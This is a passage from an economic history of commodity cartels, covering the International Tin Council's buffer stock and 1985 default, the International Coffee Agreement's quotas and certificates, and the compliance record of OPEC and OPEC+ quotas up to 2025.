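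The members still had a reason to keep defending the price, because the buffer stock was buying tin they would otherwise have had to sell for less. Christopher Gilbert, an economist writing in *Safeguarding food security in volatile global markets* (Prakash, 2011), points out that export quotas give producers an incentive to produce less, because they must hold unsold output at their own expense. A buffer stock removes much of that incentive. A promise to buy at the floor also discourages private traders from holding stocks, so the public stock can end up with the whole surplus, as it did in tin.

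### Buying on credit

The sixth agreement, which began in 1982, was supposed to have a stock of 50,000 tonnes, with governments paying for 30,000 and loans covering the rest. But the United States and Bolivia left, and the remaining governments paid for only 20,000. The stock's manager bought 51,665 tonnes in 1982 alone.

He could do this because banks would lend him 70 to 75 per cent of the value of any tin he pledged. He used each loan to buy more tin, then pledged that tin for another loan. At 75 per cent, he could eventually turn £100 of tin into a holding worth £400, with £300 of debt. If the price then fell by 10 per cent, the holding would be worth £360 and support only £270 of debt. To get back within the limit by selling, he would have to sell a third of his tin, which would lower the price again.

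He also bought tin for future delivery, which took less cash. This supported the market price, and with it the value of the tin he had already pledged, so he could borrow more. Forward purchases counted towards the maximum stock the treaty allowed. To get around that limit, he used "special borrows", in which a broker bought tin and agreed to sell it to the Council later. The broker owned the tin in the meantime, so it did not appear in the Council's figures.

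Even the member governments could not see the full position. They received edited quarterly reports that arrived months late, and the published statistics left out the special borrows. Britain and the European Community tried to get better information in 1983, but the members could not agree on a change.

Exchange rates made the scheme more fragile. Since 1972 the Council had set its price band in Malaysian ringgit, which moved with the US dollar, but it borrowed and traded in London in sterling. As the dollar rose, the floor price went from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985, so each purchase cost the Council more sterling. When the pound recovered in April and May 1985, the London price fell, the tin pledged as collateral lost value, and banks and brokers asked for more collateral than the manager could provide.

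In February 1984 a Bank of England official warned the London Metal Exchange, where most of the trading took place, not to assume that governments would step in if the manager ran out of money. In March 1985 the Council allowed the manager to let the price slip below the floor, but did not lower the floor itself. In May its chairman warned the members that the Council could become insolvent. Canada wanted a lower floor, but Malaysia opposed any reduction and had the votes to prevent one.

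### The default

On 24 October 1985, after its banks had frozen its credit, the Council told the Exchange that it could no longer support the price. The Exchange suspended tin trading that day and did not resume it until June 1989.

An auditors' report that leaked in December put the Council's gross liabilities at £897 million. It owed about a third to 16 banks and other lenders and the rest to metal brokers. The manager controlled some 79,000 tonnes of tin, including the special borrows, although the treaty allowed him only about 63,000. He had agreed to buy another 63,500. Allowing for contracts already priced, about 121,000 tonnes would probably have to be sold, enough to supply the world for eight months.

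The creditors proposed a new company that would sell the tin gradually over three years, with £200 million from governments and £70 million from brokers and banks. Most members supported the plan conditionally, but Indonesia and Thailand rejected it in March 1986. Indonesia objected to its £15 million share of the cost.

Tin sold for £8,330 a tonne the day before the default. It fell to about £6,000 within weeks and below £4,000 in March. In 1986 Malaysia closed 30 per cent of its mines and Thailand 40 per cent, and Bolivia eventually laid off more than 20,000 miners. In London, one of the Exchange's 28 brokers went bankrupt, and six others had to leave the trading floor.

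### Who had to pay

The Council had few assets left and was immune from most lawsuits in Britain, so its creditors sued the member states. The sixth agreement had no clause on who would pay the buffer stock's debts to outside lenders. The creditors argued that the Council was legally no more than its members acting together, that its members shared its debts as partners do, or that it had traded as their agent.

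In 1988 the English Court of Appeal rejected all three arguments by two votes to one. The majority held that the Council was a separate legal entity under international law and that nothing in the treaty made the members liable for its contracts. But the judges called the Council's resistance to paying "unbecoming to an international organization" and said the members had at least a moral duty to provide the money. The House of Lords dismissed a further appeal in 1989. That December the governments settled the creditors' £513 million claim for £182.5 million, without admitting liability.

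Chandrasekhar (1989), in *Cartel in a Can*, argued that the states should have been liable, because otherwise they have little incentive to run such organisations properly. The Council's last years support her point. Malaysia could veto a lower floor, and its mines gained from the higher price, while banks and brokers carried most of the risk.

### Was the price too high?

The simplest explanation of the collapse is that the Council chose a price the market would not support. It raised the band during a recession and never lowered it. The fall to £4,000 overstates how much too high the floor was, because buyers knew that creditors might dump eight months' supply. The manager's purchases dropped to 2,415 tonnes in 1983 and 6,727 in 1984, which suggests that the export quotas had by then removed much of the surplus, although his forward trading made the position look better than it was. Rogers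 cites a suggestion by Gilbert and Ronald Anderson that the floor might have survived if the dollar had kept rising.

The other explanation is that no price would have worked. A British House of Commons committee concluded that export quotas were "bound to fail" when the Council controlled only about half of world production. The best evidence for this view is that below £4,000 a tonne, the price no longer covered average production costs in any country except Brazil. Any floor high enough to keep the members' mines open would therefore also have made it profitable for Brazil to expand. A lower floor would have slowed Brazil's growth and made the stock cheaper to finance, but it would not have solved the problem.

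The design also helps explain why the price was too high. Members disagreed about whether the agreement was meant to steady the price or raise it, and Mallory considers this disagreement the most important cause of the collapse. The voting rules let one large producer block a reduction in the price. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) concluded that such agreements need realistic prices and control of a high proportion of production.

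John Hillman, whose history of tin control the International Tin Association has summarised, warns against dismissing commodity control because the Council failed. He notes that the unregulated market later produced both extremely low and extremely high prices. Producers returned to quotas in March 1987, when the Association of Tin Producing Countries, which now included Bolivia, began limiting exports without a buffer stock. Brazil and China cooperated without joining. By April 1989 most of the surplus had gone and the price had recovered to 93 per cent of its pre-crash level.

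The recovery soon brought new production, and by the end of 1989 the price had fallen back to its 1987 level. Malaysia accused Brazil and China of exceeding their quotas. Thoburn writes in *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement* that sales from those two countries did much to make the new cartel ineffective.

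## The International Coffee Agreement, 1962 to 1989

Governments signed the International Coffee Agreement in 1962 and renewed it in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Under the agreement, exporting countries accepted quotas, and customs officers in importing countries refused coffee that arrived without proof that it fell within one. Tin-importing countries, by contrast, voted on the price of tin but did not keep Brazilian tin out. *Impact of the International Coffee Agreement's Export Quota System*, by the World Bank economists Akiyama and Varangis (1989), puts the exporting members' share of world coffee exports at over 95 per cent and the importing members' share of world imports at 85 to 90 per cent.

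### Producers on their own

Brazil and Colombia had first tried to support the price of coffee without the buyers. In December 1936 they agreed on minimum prices in New York of 10.5 cents a pound for Brazilian coffee and 12 cents or slightly more for Colombian (Robles-Baez, Medina and Bucheli, 2025, *The Political Economy of Commodity Cartel Formation*). Colombian coffee was milder and sold at a premium, and within weeks the two countries were quarrelling over how large that premium should be.

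Colombia also had to buy enough coffee to hold up its price. Its growers' federation first estimated the cost at 500,000 pesos, but by April 1937 it had raised its estimate to 6 million. The central bank agreed that month to lend 400,000. Brazil, which was burning a million sacks a month to support the market, lost patience and returned to open competition that November.

A second attempt succeeded in 1940 because the United States took part. The war had closed Europe's markets, which left Americans as almost the only buyers, and the US government wanted Latin American support. It agreed to a quota for each exporting country, and its customs service could count imports by origin, so Brazil and Colombia no longer had to trust each other. Robles-Baez and colleagues consider this outside enforcement essential, but they also note that Colombia had by then built the warehouses and financial institutions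 it had lacked in 1936.

### Why Americans agreed to pay more

After World War II, the United States at first refused to join a long-term coffee treaty. The Kennedy administration changed course because it feared that economic failure in Latin America would spread communism, according to *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability* (Foli, 1995). Coffee provided more than half of all exports in six Latin American countries, and its price in 1962 and most of 1963 was the lowest in 14 years. *Coffee* (GAO, 1977), a report by Congress's auditors, says the United States joined mainly to steady the prices and export income of developing countries.

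Supporting the price of coffee was a form of foreign aid that American coffee drinkers paid for directly. Five senators objected to this arrangement in the Senate Finance Committee's *Coffee* (1965). They calculated that each extra cent per pound cost American consumers $32.5 million a year, and that the 15-cent rise since the United States joined the agreement therefore cost them about $487 million a year. The senators attributed the whole increase to the agreement, which overstates its effect, because frost and drought had severely damaged Brazil's crop in 1963.

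The importers did have some protection. Each year's quotas needed two-thirds of the votes of both the exporting and the importing countries, and if the members failed to agree, nobody's exports were limited. The United States held at least 400 of the importers' 1,000 votes, enough to block quotas it considered too small. Exporters could likewise block an increase during the year. In November 1963, with the price rising, a proposal to raise quotas by 2.25 per cent failed by 25 votes. Three months later the members approved a 5 per cent increase. The dissenting senators attributed the approval to Congress, which had been threatening not to pass the law needed to enforce the agreement.

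American coffee companies supported the treaty even though it raised the price of their main ingredient. They feared that economic disruption in Latin America would make coffee hard to obtain. They could also pass much of the cost on to consumers. Between 1963 and 1964, the average price of Brazilian beans in New York and the retail price of coffee both rose by about 12 cents a pound.

*Why did big coffee seek regulation?* (1992) suggests a further reason. Large roasters had enough market power to push down the price of beans, which hurt the roasters themselves in the long run. Suppose a pound of coffee costs 15 cents to pick, or 30 cents including the cost of planting the tree. Roasters would like to promise planters 30 cents so that they plant enough trees. But once the trees bear fruit, planters will sell for anything above 15 cents, and the roasters have no reason to pay more. Planters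 foresee this and plant too few trees. An agreement that keeps the price up at harvest time makes the roasters' promise believable. This is a theory, and Foli's simpler account of the roasters' motives may be enough.

### Certificates and stamps

The International Coffee Organization in London ran the system. Its members set total exports for each year beginning in October and divided them among the exporting countries, largely according to their past exports. The organization then gave each country stamps for its quota. A country with a quota of a million 60-kilogram bags received stamps for 60,000 tonnes.

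Each shipment to an importing member needed a certificate of origin carrying stamps for its full weight. Customs officers at the port of entry checked the certificates, and the organisation used them to count each country's exports. A country that had used up its stamps could no longer sell to importing members, even if its own officials were willing to overlook the excess.

In 1965, Congress gave the President power to turn away uncertified coffee. Coffee often passed through several countries on its way to a roaster, so the rules had to cover indirect shipments too. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties*, coffee from a member country needs a valid certificate of origin, re-export, reshipment or transit. According to the International Coffee Organization's *Glossary Of Terms Used*, certificates of transit also needed stamps matching the coffee's net weight.

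As with the certificates for East Texas oil, violations came to light almost immediately if the coffee arrived openly. Customs officers also worked for governments that wanted the quotas to hold, although individual importers would happily have bought cheaper coffee.

The 1965 law also let the President limit imports from countries outside the agreement. This gave countries a reason to join, because those that stayed out could not count on selling freely to the largest buyer. Members had 95 per cent of exports. With that share, a demand elasticity of 0.19 (an estimate that Foli cites) and an elasticity of 2 for outsiders' supply, the formula for a cartel facing outsiders gives an elasticity of demand for members' coffee of 0.31, compared with 2.23 for the tin producers in 1984. At 0.31, members could raise the price by 10 per cent and lose only about 3 per cent of their sales.

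### Coffee at half price

The exporters' main difficulty was handling their own surplus. The agreement had no buffer stock, so each country had to store whatever exceeded its quota. Growers kept producing because most of their costs were in clearing land and planting trees, while picking the beans cost relatively little.

The quotas did not cover sales to countries outside the agreement, including the Soviet Union, most of Eastern Europe and most developing countries, so exporters could sell their surplus there. According to Akiyama and Varangis, some exporters with large stocks reportedly gave discounts of up to 50 per cent, and many took goods instead of money. A country that had used all its stamps could not sell more coffee to members, so even half price was better than paying for storage. Under the 1983 agreement, exporters promised not to charge non-members less than members (Schneider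 and Gallagher, *Coffee and Tea*, 1994). The organisation tried to penalise those that broke this promise, with limited success.

Some of this coffee was then smuggled back into member countries, where traders called it "tourist coffee". At the average 1988 price, a bag was worth $152 in a member country. A trader who bought one outside at the largest reported discount and brought it in with false papers could make up to $76, less freight and forgery costs. Smith (2004) writes in *The Modern Coffee Crisis* that smugglers often violated the quotas. How much coffee they moved is unclear, and Akiyama and Varangis found no reliable data even on the prices non-members paid.

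The quotas raised prices despite the leak, partly because non-members took only 10 to 15 per cent of world imports. The discounts did more political damage, because Americans were paying up to twice as much as buyers in the Soviet bloc under a policy meant to keep communism out of Latin America.

### Frost, drought and suspended quotas

The agreement's members limited exports only when coffee was cheap or likely to become cheap. The quotas were in force for about 16 of the 26 years from 1963 to 1989.

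| Period | Quotas | What brought the period to an end |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 to December 1972 | In force | Members could not agree on prices and quotas |
| December 1972 to September 1980 | None | The price fell after its peak in 1977 |
| October 1980 to February 1986 | In force | Drought in Brazil sent the price up |
| February 1986 to September 1987 | None | The price fell again |
| October 1987 to July 1989 | In force | Negotiations over a new agreement failed |

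Quotas were no longer in force when frost hit Brazil in July 1975. The frost killed or badly damaged 1.5 billion of the country's 2.9 billion coffee trees, and by 1977 the price had reached $3.79 a kilogram. Members signed a new agreement in 1976 but had no need to restrict exports while the price was so high. Brazil began a $1 billion replanting programme, and Colombia planted 200,000 hectares. Coffee trees take three to five years to bear a crop, so much of this new coffee was reaching the market by the time members restored quotas in October 1980.

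The cartel in Rotemberg and Saloner's model loosens its limits in a boom, and the coffee exporters went further by dropping theirs altogether. After a frost, a country with coffee to sell could sell all of it without breaking the agreement, and importing countries did not have to enforce a shortage against their own consumers.

### What the quotas did to prices and incomes

Akiyama and Varangis built a model of the coffee market, covering 31 exporting countries and regions and 22 importing countries, to estimate what would have happened without quotas between 1981 and 1985. In the model, farmers in the main producing countries planted trees according to the price they were paid, and the number of trees determined later harvests. The model then calculated the world price at which exports matched demand in the importing member countries. When they ran it for 1974 to 1984, its results followed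 actual prices and production closely.

They found that the quotas raised the price in the early 1980s but lowered it later. Without quotas, low prices would have discouraged production, and when the drought came, the 1986 price would have been 24 per cent higher. Yet most exporting countries, except Brazil and Colombia, earned less in real terms than they would have without quotas.

The difference comes from market share. When a country exports more, it lowers the price of everything it sells, and a larger exporter loses more from this. If demand has an elasticity of 0.2 and other countries don't change their exports, a country with 5 per cent of the market gains 75 per cent of the price of an extra bag after this loss, while a country with 20 per cent gains nothing. Quotas therefore cost large exporters little and gave them a higher price, but small exporters gave up worthwhile sales. The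 model took exports to non-members as given, so it could not show how the discount trade would have changed without quotas.

Igami (2015), in *Market Power in International Commodity Trade*, used a standard oligopoly model and changes in the structure of the coffee market over time to compare the price with the level that ordinary (Cournot) competition would have produced. He estimated that the agreement raised the price by 75 per cent and transferred about $12 billion a year from consumers to exporting countries, and that its end accounted for four-fifths of the later fall in price.

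Those figures fit the market data reasonably well. Undoing a 75 per cent price increase lowers the price by 43 per cent, which is about four-fifths of the 54 per cent fall in coffee prices between 1988 and 1992. The $12 billion is presumably in a later year's dollars, because 43 per cent of the $14.3 billion that the exporting members earned in 1986 is only about $6 billion.

Both studies conclude that quotas supported the price of coffee. Igami finds that exporting countries gained as a group, while Akiyama and Varangis find that most of them lost. Both findings can be true if Brazil and Colombia took most of the gain.

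Little of the gain from the quotas seems to have reached farmers. A quota leaves more coffee in a country than its exporters may ship, so they can pay growers less for it. Bohman and Jarvis, in *The International Coffee Agreement*, found evidence that quotas reduced the price paid to growers in most producing countries, with governments and exporters keeping most of the difference.

### The breakdown of July 1989

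The 1983 agreement was due to expire in September 1989. According to Akiyama and Varangis, importing countries mainly complained that the division of quotas was too rigid and that non-members were getting coffee too cheaply.

Basing quotas on past exports made the original deal easier to reach, because it guaranteed the large exporters their existing shares. It also stopped smaller exporters from growing, however cheaply they could produce. Raising one member's share meant cutting another's, and the countries that would lose had votes. Schneider and Gallagher describe such changes as extremely difficult politically.

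The quota shares became harder to defend as tastes changed. Drinkers in rich countries increasingly wanted mild arabica coffee, grown in Colombia and Central America, rather than the more bitter robusta that came mainly from Africa and Asia. Roasters could bid up the price of mild coffee, but the quotas stopped its exporters from sending them more. Robusta sold for 10 per cent less than arabica in 1987 and about 40 per cent less in the first half of 1990. The end of the quotas can't explain all of that change, because no quotas were in force for most of 1987 either.

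American interest had also faded. The United States bought more than half of the world's coffee imports in 1960. When the Senate Finance Committee held a hearing on the agreement in 1983 or 1984, the country had 30 per cent of the importers' votes, slightly too few to block a decision alone. The Reagan administration still wanted to stay in. Smith links the collapse to American withdrawal as the Cold War ended, but the timing fits only loosely, since the quotas lapsed four months before the Berlin Wall opened. The quarrels over shares and discounts were already serious by then, and an American government less worried about Latin America had less reason to tolerate them.

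Rising production outside the agreement probably mattered less. *Influence of Trade Regimes and Agreements on AKST*, from the agricultural report Weltagrarbericht, calls it a big factor in the collapse, and quotas do leave little room for newcomers. But members still accounted for nearly all exports in 1989. Vietnam, which later became one of the largest producers, grew only 1 per cent of the world's coffee in the 1988/89 season.

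### Who lost

After the quotas ended, exporters shipped more coffee but earned less. The average price fell from $2.54 a kilogram in 1988 to $1.18 in 1992. Exporting members' revenue dropped from $8.6 billion in 1989 to $6.7 billion in 1990.

Expansion by low-cost growers in Brazil and Vietnam can't explain this slump. Brazil's harvest was only 14 per cent larger in 1991/92 than in 1988/89, and Vietnam still produced little more than 1 per cent of the world's coffee. The Cato Institute attributes a later slump, around 2000, mainly to such expansion, and that may be right.

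Colombia could make up for some of the fall in price by selling more, as the coffee it had available for export rose from 8.9 million bags in 1988/89 to 16.6 million in 1991/92. Robusta growers had a harder time, as the price of their coffee fell to 86 cents a kilogram in May 1992. Low prices also did serious damage in Central America, where coffee brought in 45 per cent of El Salvador's foreign exchange in 1991. Rwanda had been earning about 80 per cent of its income from coffee exports, according to The Nation's *Coffee Prices Have Collapsed, Threatening the Livelihood of Millions*. The article calls the price collapse a major contributor to the upheaval that culminated in the 1994 genocide, but Rwanda was also at war from 1990, so it is hard to say how much the price of coffee mattered.

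Exporters wanted the quotas back, but American companies no longer supported them by 1992, when the companies' trade association told the government that unrestricted trade served consumers and the industry best. In September 1993, 28 producing countries with nearly 90 per cent of world output formed their own association and agreed to hold back part of their exports. The price rose from less than 70 cents a pound that October to more than a dollar by May 1994. But no customs service abroad checked their shipments, and an analyst quoted by the New York Times called the scheme "an honesty plan". Foli, writing in 1995, doubted that the scheme would keep prices stable for long.

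## OPEC and OPEC+ quotas since 1982

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which five governments founded in 1960, has set production quotas for its members since 1982. Its founders modeled it on the Railroad Commission of Texas, according to *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (Colgan 2014). But OPEC has no federal government to keep oil produced above quota off the market, and oil exporters have never had the help from foreign customs officers that coffee exporters had until 1989. Since late 2016, Russia, Kazakhstan and several other exporters have limited their output together with OPEC, in a group called OPEC+.

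### Baselines and reserves

OPEC's ministers agree on a production total for the group and a quota for each member. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a change. *Inscrutable OPEC?* (Smith 2003) found that in the first twenty years of quotas, the ministers revised them only about once every 7.6 months, and sometimes waited even when most observers thought a change was overdue.

OPEC+ usually sets a quota by subtracting a cut from a baseline, which may be a member's output in a past month or a figure the ministers negotiate. If everyone cuts by 23 per cent, a member with a baseline of 4 million barrels a day can produce 385,000 barrels a day more than one with a baseline of 3.5 million. At $60 a barrel, that is worth about $8 billion a year. In July 2021 the United Arab Emirates, which had invested heavily in new wells, held up an agreement for about two weeks until the others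 promised it a higher baseline. Angola left OPEC at the start of 2024 after rejecting a lower quota.

In the 1980s members also wanted reserves to count toward quotas, so a larger reserve figure helped a member argue for a larger quota. The reserves they reported soon grew. The CIA's *The Saudi Oil Offensive* (1986) put Saudi reserves at 170 billion barrels. By 1990 Saudi Arabia was reporting more than 250 billion, and several other members had announced similar jumps. New discoveries can't explain these increases, because discoveries in the Middle East had declined sharply, as Gately (1986) noted in *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse*. Some of the increases may have corrected cautious estimates by the foreign companies that had run the fields, but outsiders had no way to tell.

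### Estimating output from outside

An OPEC member that exceeds its quota has a reason to deny it. In September 1986, Saudi Arabia's quota was 4.35 million barrels a day. *Saudis exceed oil quota*, a newspaper article from that month, reported that the country had pumped 5.1 million a day in the first five days. *Saudi Arabia denies oil cheating* (The Press, 1986) reported a Saudi source's reply that output had not reached the quota. The source cited the production figures that members submitted to an OPEC committee.

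OPEC now judges compliance mainly by averaging estimates from trade journals and consultancies, which it calls secondary sources. Analysts track the tankers leaving each country's ports, estimate their cargoes, and add the oil sent to local refineries or into storage. These estimates are imprecise. Colgan calculated that nine main members exceeded their quotas by an average of 10 per cent between 1982 and 2009. He notes that Smith got 4 per cent for a different period, using what seem to be the same American data.

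Even so, a member can hardly hide several hundred thousand extra barrels a day for more than a month or two. The cartel in the four-firm example could tolerate a detection lag of nine quarters, so OPEC's quotas are weakened by the difficulty of deciding what to do about a known cheater rather than by slow detection.

### Why antitrust law does not reach OPEC

Private oil companies that agreed to cut output would violate American antitrust law. In December 1978 a trade union, the International Association of Machinists, sued OPEC and its 13 members for fixing prices. A trial court ruled for the defendants, although none of them appeared. It held that foreign states were immune from the suit because controlling a country's natural resources is a governmental rather than a commercial activity. It also held that the antitrust statute did not apply to foreign states, and that the union had not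 shown that OPEC caused American prices to rise.

In *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers v. OPEC* (1981), the Ninth Circuit upheld the result for a different reason, the act of state doctrine, under which American courts avoid judging the legality of foreign governments' sovereign acts. The injunction the union wanted would have required an American court to tell foreign states how to profit from their own oil. A ruling that OPEC was acting legally could also have strengthened OPEC's position if Congress or the President later chose to condemn it. The judges added that there was no international consensus against such cartels.

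The Supreme Court has since weakened both defences, narrowing the act of state doctrine in 1990 and state immunity in 1992, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*. Under the 1992 ruling, a state's activity is commercial if a private party could do the same thing, and private firms can limit production. Later suits against OPEC have nonetheless failed. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a law, NOPEC, that would remove both defences. The 2019 version would have made it a crime for foreign states to limit oil production together, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No Oil Producing and Exporting Cartels (NOPEC) Act of 2019*.

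### The swing producer, 1982 to 1985

OPEC adopted quotas because it had raised its price too far. After the price doubled in 1979 and 1980, world demand fell by about 10 per cent and new oil arrived from Mexico and the North Sea. Demand for OPEC's oil fell by almost 40 per cent between 1979 and 1982.

Saudi Arabia cut its output the most. It initially refused to acknowledge a formal quota and acted as the swing producer, lowering its output to support the price. Gately found that between 1979 and 1985 every member's output fell by at least 20 per cent, and Saudi output by more than 60 per cent. The annual figures below come from MEES's *1983 Saudi Oil Production and Revenue* and the monthly figures from the CIA memo.

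| Period | Saudi output, million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| 1981 | 9.8 |
| 1982 | 6.5 |
| 1983 | 5.0 |
| August 1985 | 2.2 |
| February 1986 | 4.7 |

As in the coffee agreement, the smaller members had much less reason to limit production. With a demand elasticity of 0.2, an extra barrel adds 90 per cent of its price to the revenue of a country with 2 per cent of the world market, but only 40 per cent for a country with 12 per cent, which was Saudi Arabia's share in 2009.

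The CIA reported that in early 1985 OPEC was producing more than its ceiling of 16 million barrels a day and that 12 of its 13 members were at or above their quotas. Nigeria at times exceeded its quota by more than 300,000 barrels a day. When Saudi Arabia cut its output in April, Iran soon made up the difference. Saudi Arabia was supporting Iraq in its war with Iran, so by cutting its output it was helping its rival fund its army.

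Saudi oil income fell from $110 billion in 1981 to about $27 billion in 1985. At mid-1985 output, it would have been only $13 billion a year, and the CIA estimated that without deep spending cuts the country would run out of liquid reserves in two years. In June 1985, King Fahd warned the other OPEC members that if some felt free to act as they liked, all should have the same freedom, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Said to Have Exceeded OPEC Quota*.

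### The price collapse of 1986

Saudi Arabia stopped acting as OPEC's swing producer in late summer 1985. It won back customers with netback contracts, which tied the price of crude to what the refined products sold for, so refiners risked little if prices fell while the oil was at sea. Exxon, Texaco and Mobil agreed to buy up to 800,000 barrels a day on these terms, probably at $2 to $3 below the $28 price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Drop Price of Oil, Report Says*. In December OPEC as a whole decided to pursue market share.

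OPEC's output rose by about 4 million barrels a day, or 25 per cent, between August 1985 and mid-1986. More than half of the increase came from Saudi Arabia. The price of crude fell from over $30 a barrel in late November 1985 to about $12 in the first half of 1986.

Saudi Arabia could afford this because it had so much idle capacity. By February its exports had more than tripled. At that export rate, it would earn $21 billion a year if the price averaged $15 a barrel, about half its former level, compared with the $13 billion it could expect from restraining output. The CIA calculated that Saudi Arabia could match its mid-1985 income at any price above $5. Members already producing close to capacity could not make up for lower prices by selling more, and OPEC's total revenue fell sharply.

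Saudi Arabia increased production partly to retaliate against members that had ignored their quotas. But the CIA thought it also wanted to revive long-term demand for oil, discourage production elsewhere and put pressure on Iran. Saudi Arabia would need a price of $15 to $20 a barrel to keep its income up, but it might hold the price at $10 to $15 for several years to protect the long-term market. Other producers therefore couldn't easily tell what they had to do to end the price war.

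In March 1986 five non-OPEC oil producers attended OPEC's meeting in Geneva and urged restraint. On 5 August OPEC agreed to cut output by 20 per cent, to 16.8 million barrels a day, for September and October. Many analysts doubted that the agreement would last. Gately expected it to succeed, because at $12 a barrel even Saudi Arabia was losing revenue and would restrict its output alone if necessary. He was largely right, and the price averaged about $18 in 1987.

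After the price war, Saudi Arabia was no longer willing to be the swing producer. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Saudi Arabia again key to global crude oil market outlook* reports that Fadhil Chalabi, a former senior OPEC official, said the country held its output at about 8 million barrels a day from 1993 to 1997 while other members increased theirs. Smith cites a study by Griffin and Neilson that found Saudi Arabia played tit for tat after 1986, restraining its output when others did and raising it when they cheated.

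### Shale

In the 2000s American drillers learned to extract oil from shale by fracturing the rock, and US crude output rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 12 million in 2019. A shale well can start producing within months, while an offshore field can take many years to develop. Producers outside the cartel, as a group, therefore respond to high prices much faster than they used to.

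When oil prices began to fall in 2014, OPEC chose not to cut output. Rising shale production was the largest single cause of the fall, according to Brookings' *What past oil crashes say about today's slump*. By early 2016 oil had dropped from over $100 a barrel to under $30. US output fell by about a million barrels a day, but the surviving companies cut their costs, and output passed its old peak within two years. Low prices could drive individual drillers out of business, but the shale and the knowledge of how to drill it remained.

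OPEC responded by recruiting some of the outsiders. The table uses the formula for a cartel facing outsiders, with a demand elasticity of 0.2. OPEC alone had 41 per cent of world output in 2009, and OPEC+ had roughly 55 per cent in its early years. As before, a value above 1 in the table means a higher price reduces the group's revenue.

| Group | Outsiders respond slowly (elasticity 0.1) | Outsiders respond faster (elasticity 0.5) |
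|---|---|---|
| OPEC, 41 per cent | 0.63 | 1.21 |
| OPEC+, 55 per cent | 0.45 | 0.77 |

With these illustrative elasticities, faster entry makes restraint unprofitable for OPEC alone, and adding Russia and the others makes it profitable again. But the larger group also had to satisfy Russia, whose companies disliked losing sales to American drillers.

### The price war and record cut of 2020

In early March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic reduced demand, OPEC proposed that OPEC+ cut another 1.5 million barrels a day. Russia refused on 6 March, and the existing cuts were due to expire at the end of the month. Saudi Arabia immediately lowered its April prices by $6 a barrel for Asian buyers and $8 for European ones. On 9 March Brent, the main international benchmark, fell by 24 per cent to about $34.

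Saudi output rose from about 9.7 million barrels a day in February 2020 to about 12 million in April. Retaliating this way cost Saudi Arabia much more than it had in 1986, when the country had been using only a fraction of its capacity. A quarter more output can offset a price fall of at most 20 per cent, but Brent fell much further, dropping below $20 a barrel in April. The pandemic caused most of that fall by cutting world oil use by roughly a fifth that month.

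The price war lasted about five weeks. President Trump, worried about American producers, pressed Saudi Arabia and Russia to settle. On 12 April OPEC+ agreed to cut production by 9.7 million barrels a day from May, about a tenth of what the world had produced before the pandemic. It planned to reduce the cut to 7.7 million in July and to 5.8 million from January 2021 until April 2022, but later extended the first stage by a month. Mexico delayed the deal for several days by refusing to cut 400,000 barrels a day, until the others accepted a cut of 100,000.

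Saudi Arabia and Russia each received a baseline of 11 million barrels a day and a quota of about 8.5 million. Saudi Arabia's cut was 2.5 million barrels a day from its baseline but only 1.2 million from its February output.

The quotas were only part of the reason Brent was back above $40 by late June. Demand was recovering, and American producers, who had no quotas, cut their output by about a quarter between March and May because much of it was no longer profitable. The Railroad Commission of Texas considered bringing back prorationing that spring and decided against it. The effect of the quotas was clearer later, when OPEC+ members still held back millions of barrels a day that they could have sold at a profit.

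### Compensation plans

OPEC+ calculated that its members made only 87 per cent of the promised cuts in May 2020. In June it therefore required those that had overproduced to compensate by producing less than their quotas between July and September. A country that exceeded its quota by 100,000 barrels a day for six months could compensate by staying 50,000 below it for a year.

Such a plan is a better punishment than a price war, if the cheat carries it out. Suppose a cheat in the four-firm example produces 25 units for one quarter instead of 10, which earns it an extra 225. It then offsets the 15 extra units by producing 5 instead of 10 for three quarters. The price rises to 65 and the cheat earns 225 a quarter instead of 400, so the cuts reduce its profit by 525 in total. The honest firms earn 450 a quarter during the cuts, compared with 256 in a price war. Yet the cheat could earn 625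 in any of those quarters by cheating again, so it will make the cuts only if it expects to lose more by refusing.

OPEC+ members often failed to make up for overproduction with later cuts. The group extended the first deadline for these cuts several times, eventually to June 2022. In July 2024 Iraq, Kazakhstan and Russia published new plans to compensate for overproducing in the first half of that year. Kazakhstan instead increased its output after Chevron and its partners expanded the Tengiz field. In March 2025 the country produced about 1.85 million barrels a day, a quarter more than its quota of 1.47 million. Its energy minister argued that the government could not order the foreign companies running its largest fields to cut back.

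That April, eight OPEC+ members decided to raise their combined quotas for May by 411,000 barrels a day, three times as much as planned. Many analysts saw this as a warning to Kazakhstan and Iraq. It was a mild form of retaliation and also suited members that wanted to sell more oil.

### Do the quotas restrain anyone?

Colgan argues that OPEC is not really a cartel. Between 1982 and 2009, the combined output of the nine main members exceeded their combined quotas in 96 per cent of months. Countries that joined OPEC increased their output about as fast in the five years after joining as in the five years before. Changes in quotas explained less than 2 per cent of the monthly variation in the nine members' output. Across 42 oil-producing countries, he found no significant difference between members and non-members in the share of reserves extracted each year, after accounting for reserves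 per person, investment risk and other factors. He concludes that OPEC sets easy targets and fails to meet even those, and that governments value membership mainly for its prestige. He repeated this view in *OPEC at 60* (2020), five months after the record cut.

These findings are good evidence that members don't obey their quotas, but weaker evidence that the quotas do nothing. A country that exceeds its quota by 10 per cent may still be producing less than it would without one. The monthly correlation is weak partly because OPEC rarely changes its quotas. If ministers revise them every seven or eight months, the quotas can't explain changes in output in the months between.

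The comparison of countries is also too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Colgan estimates that membership lowers a country's annual output by 0.7 per cent of its reserves, with a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points either way. In 1986 Saudi Arabia extracted about 1 per cent of the reserves it then reported. Even if membership had halved Saudi output, the comparison would probably not have detected it.

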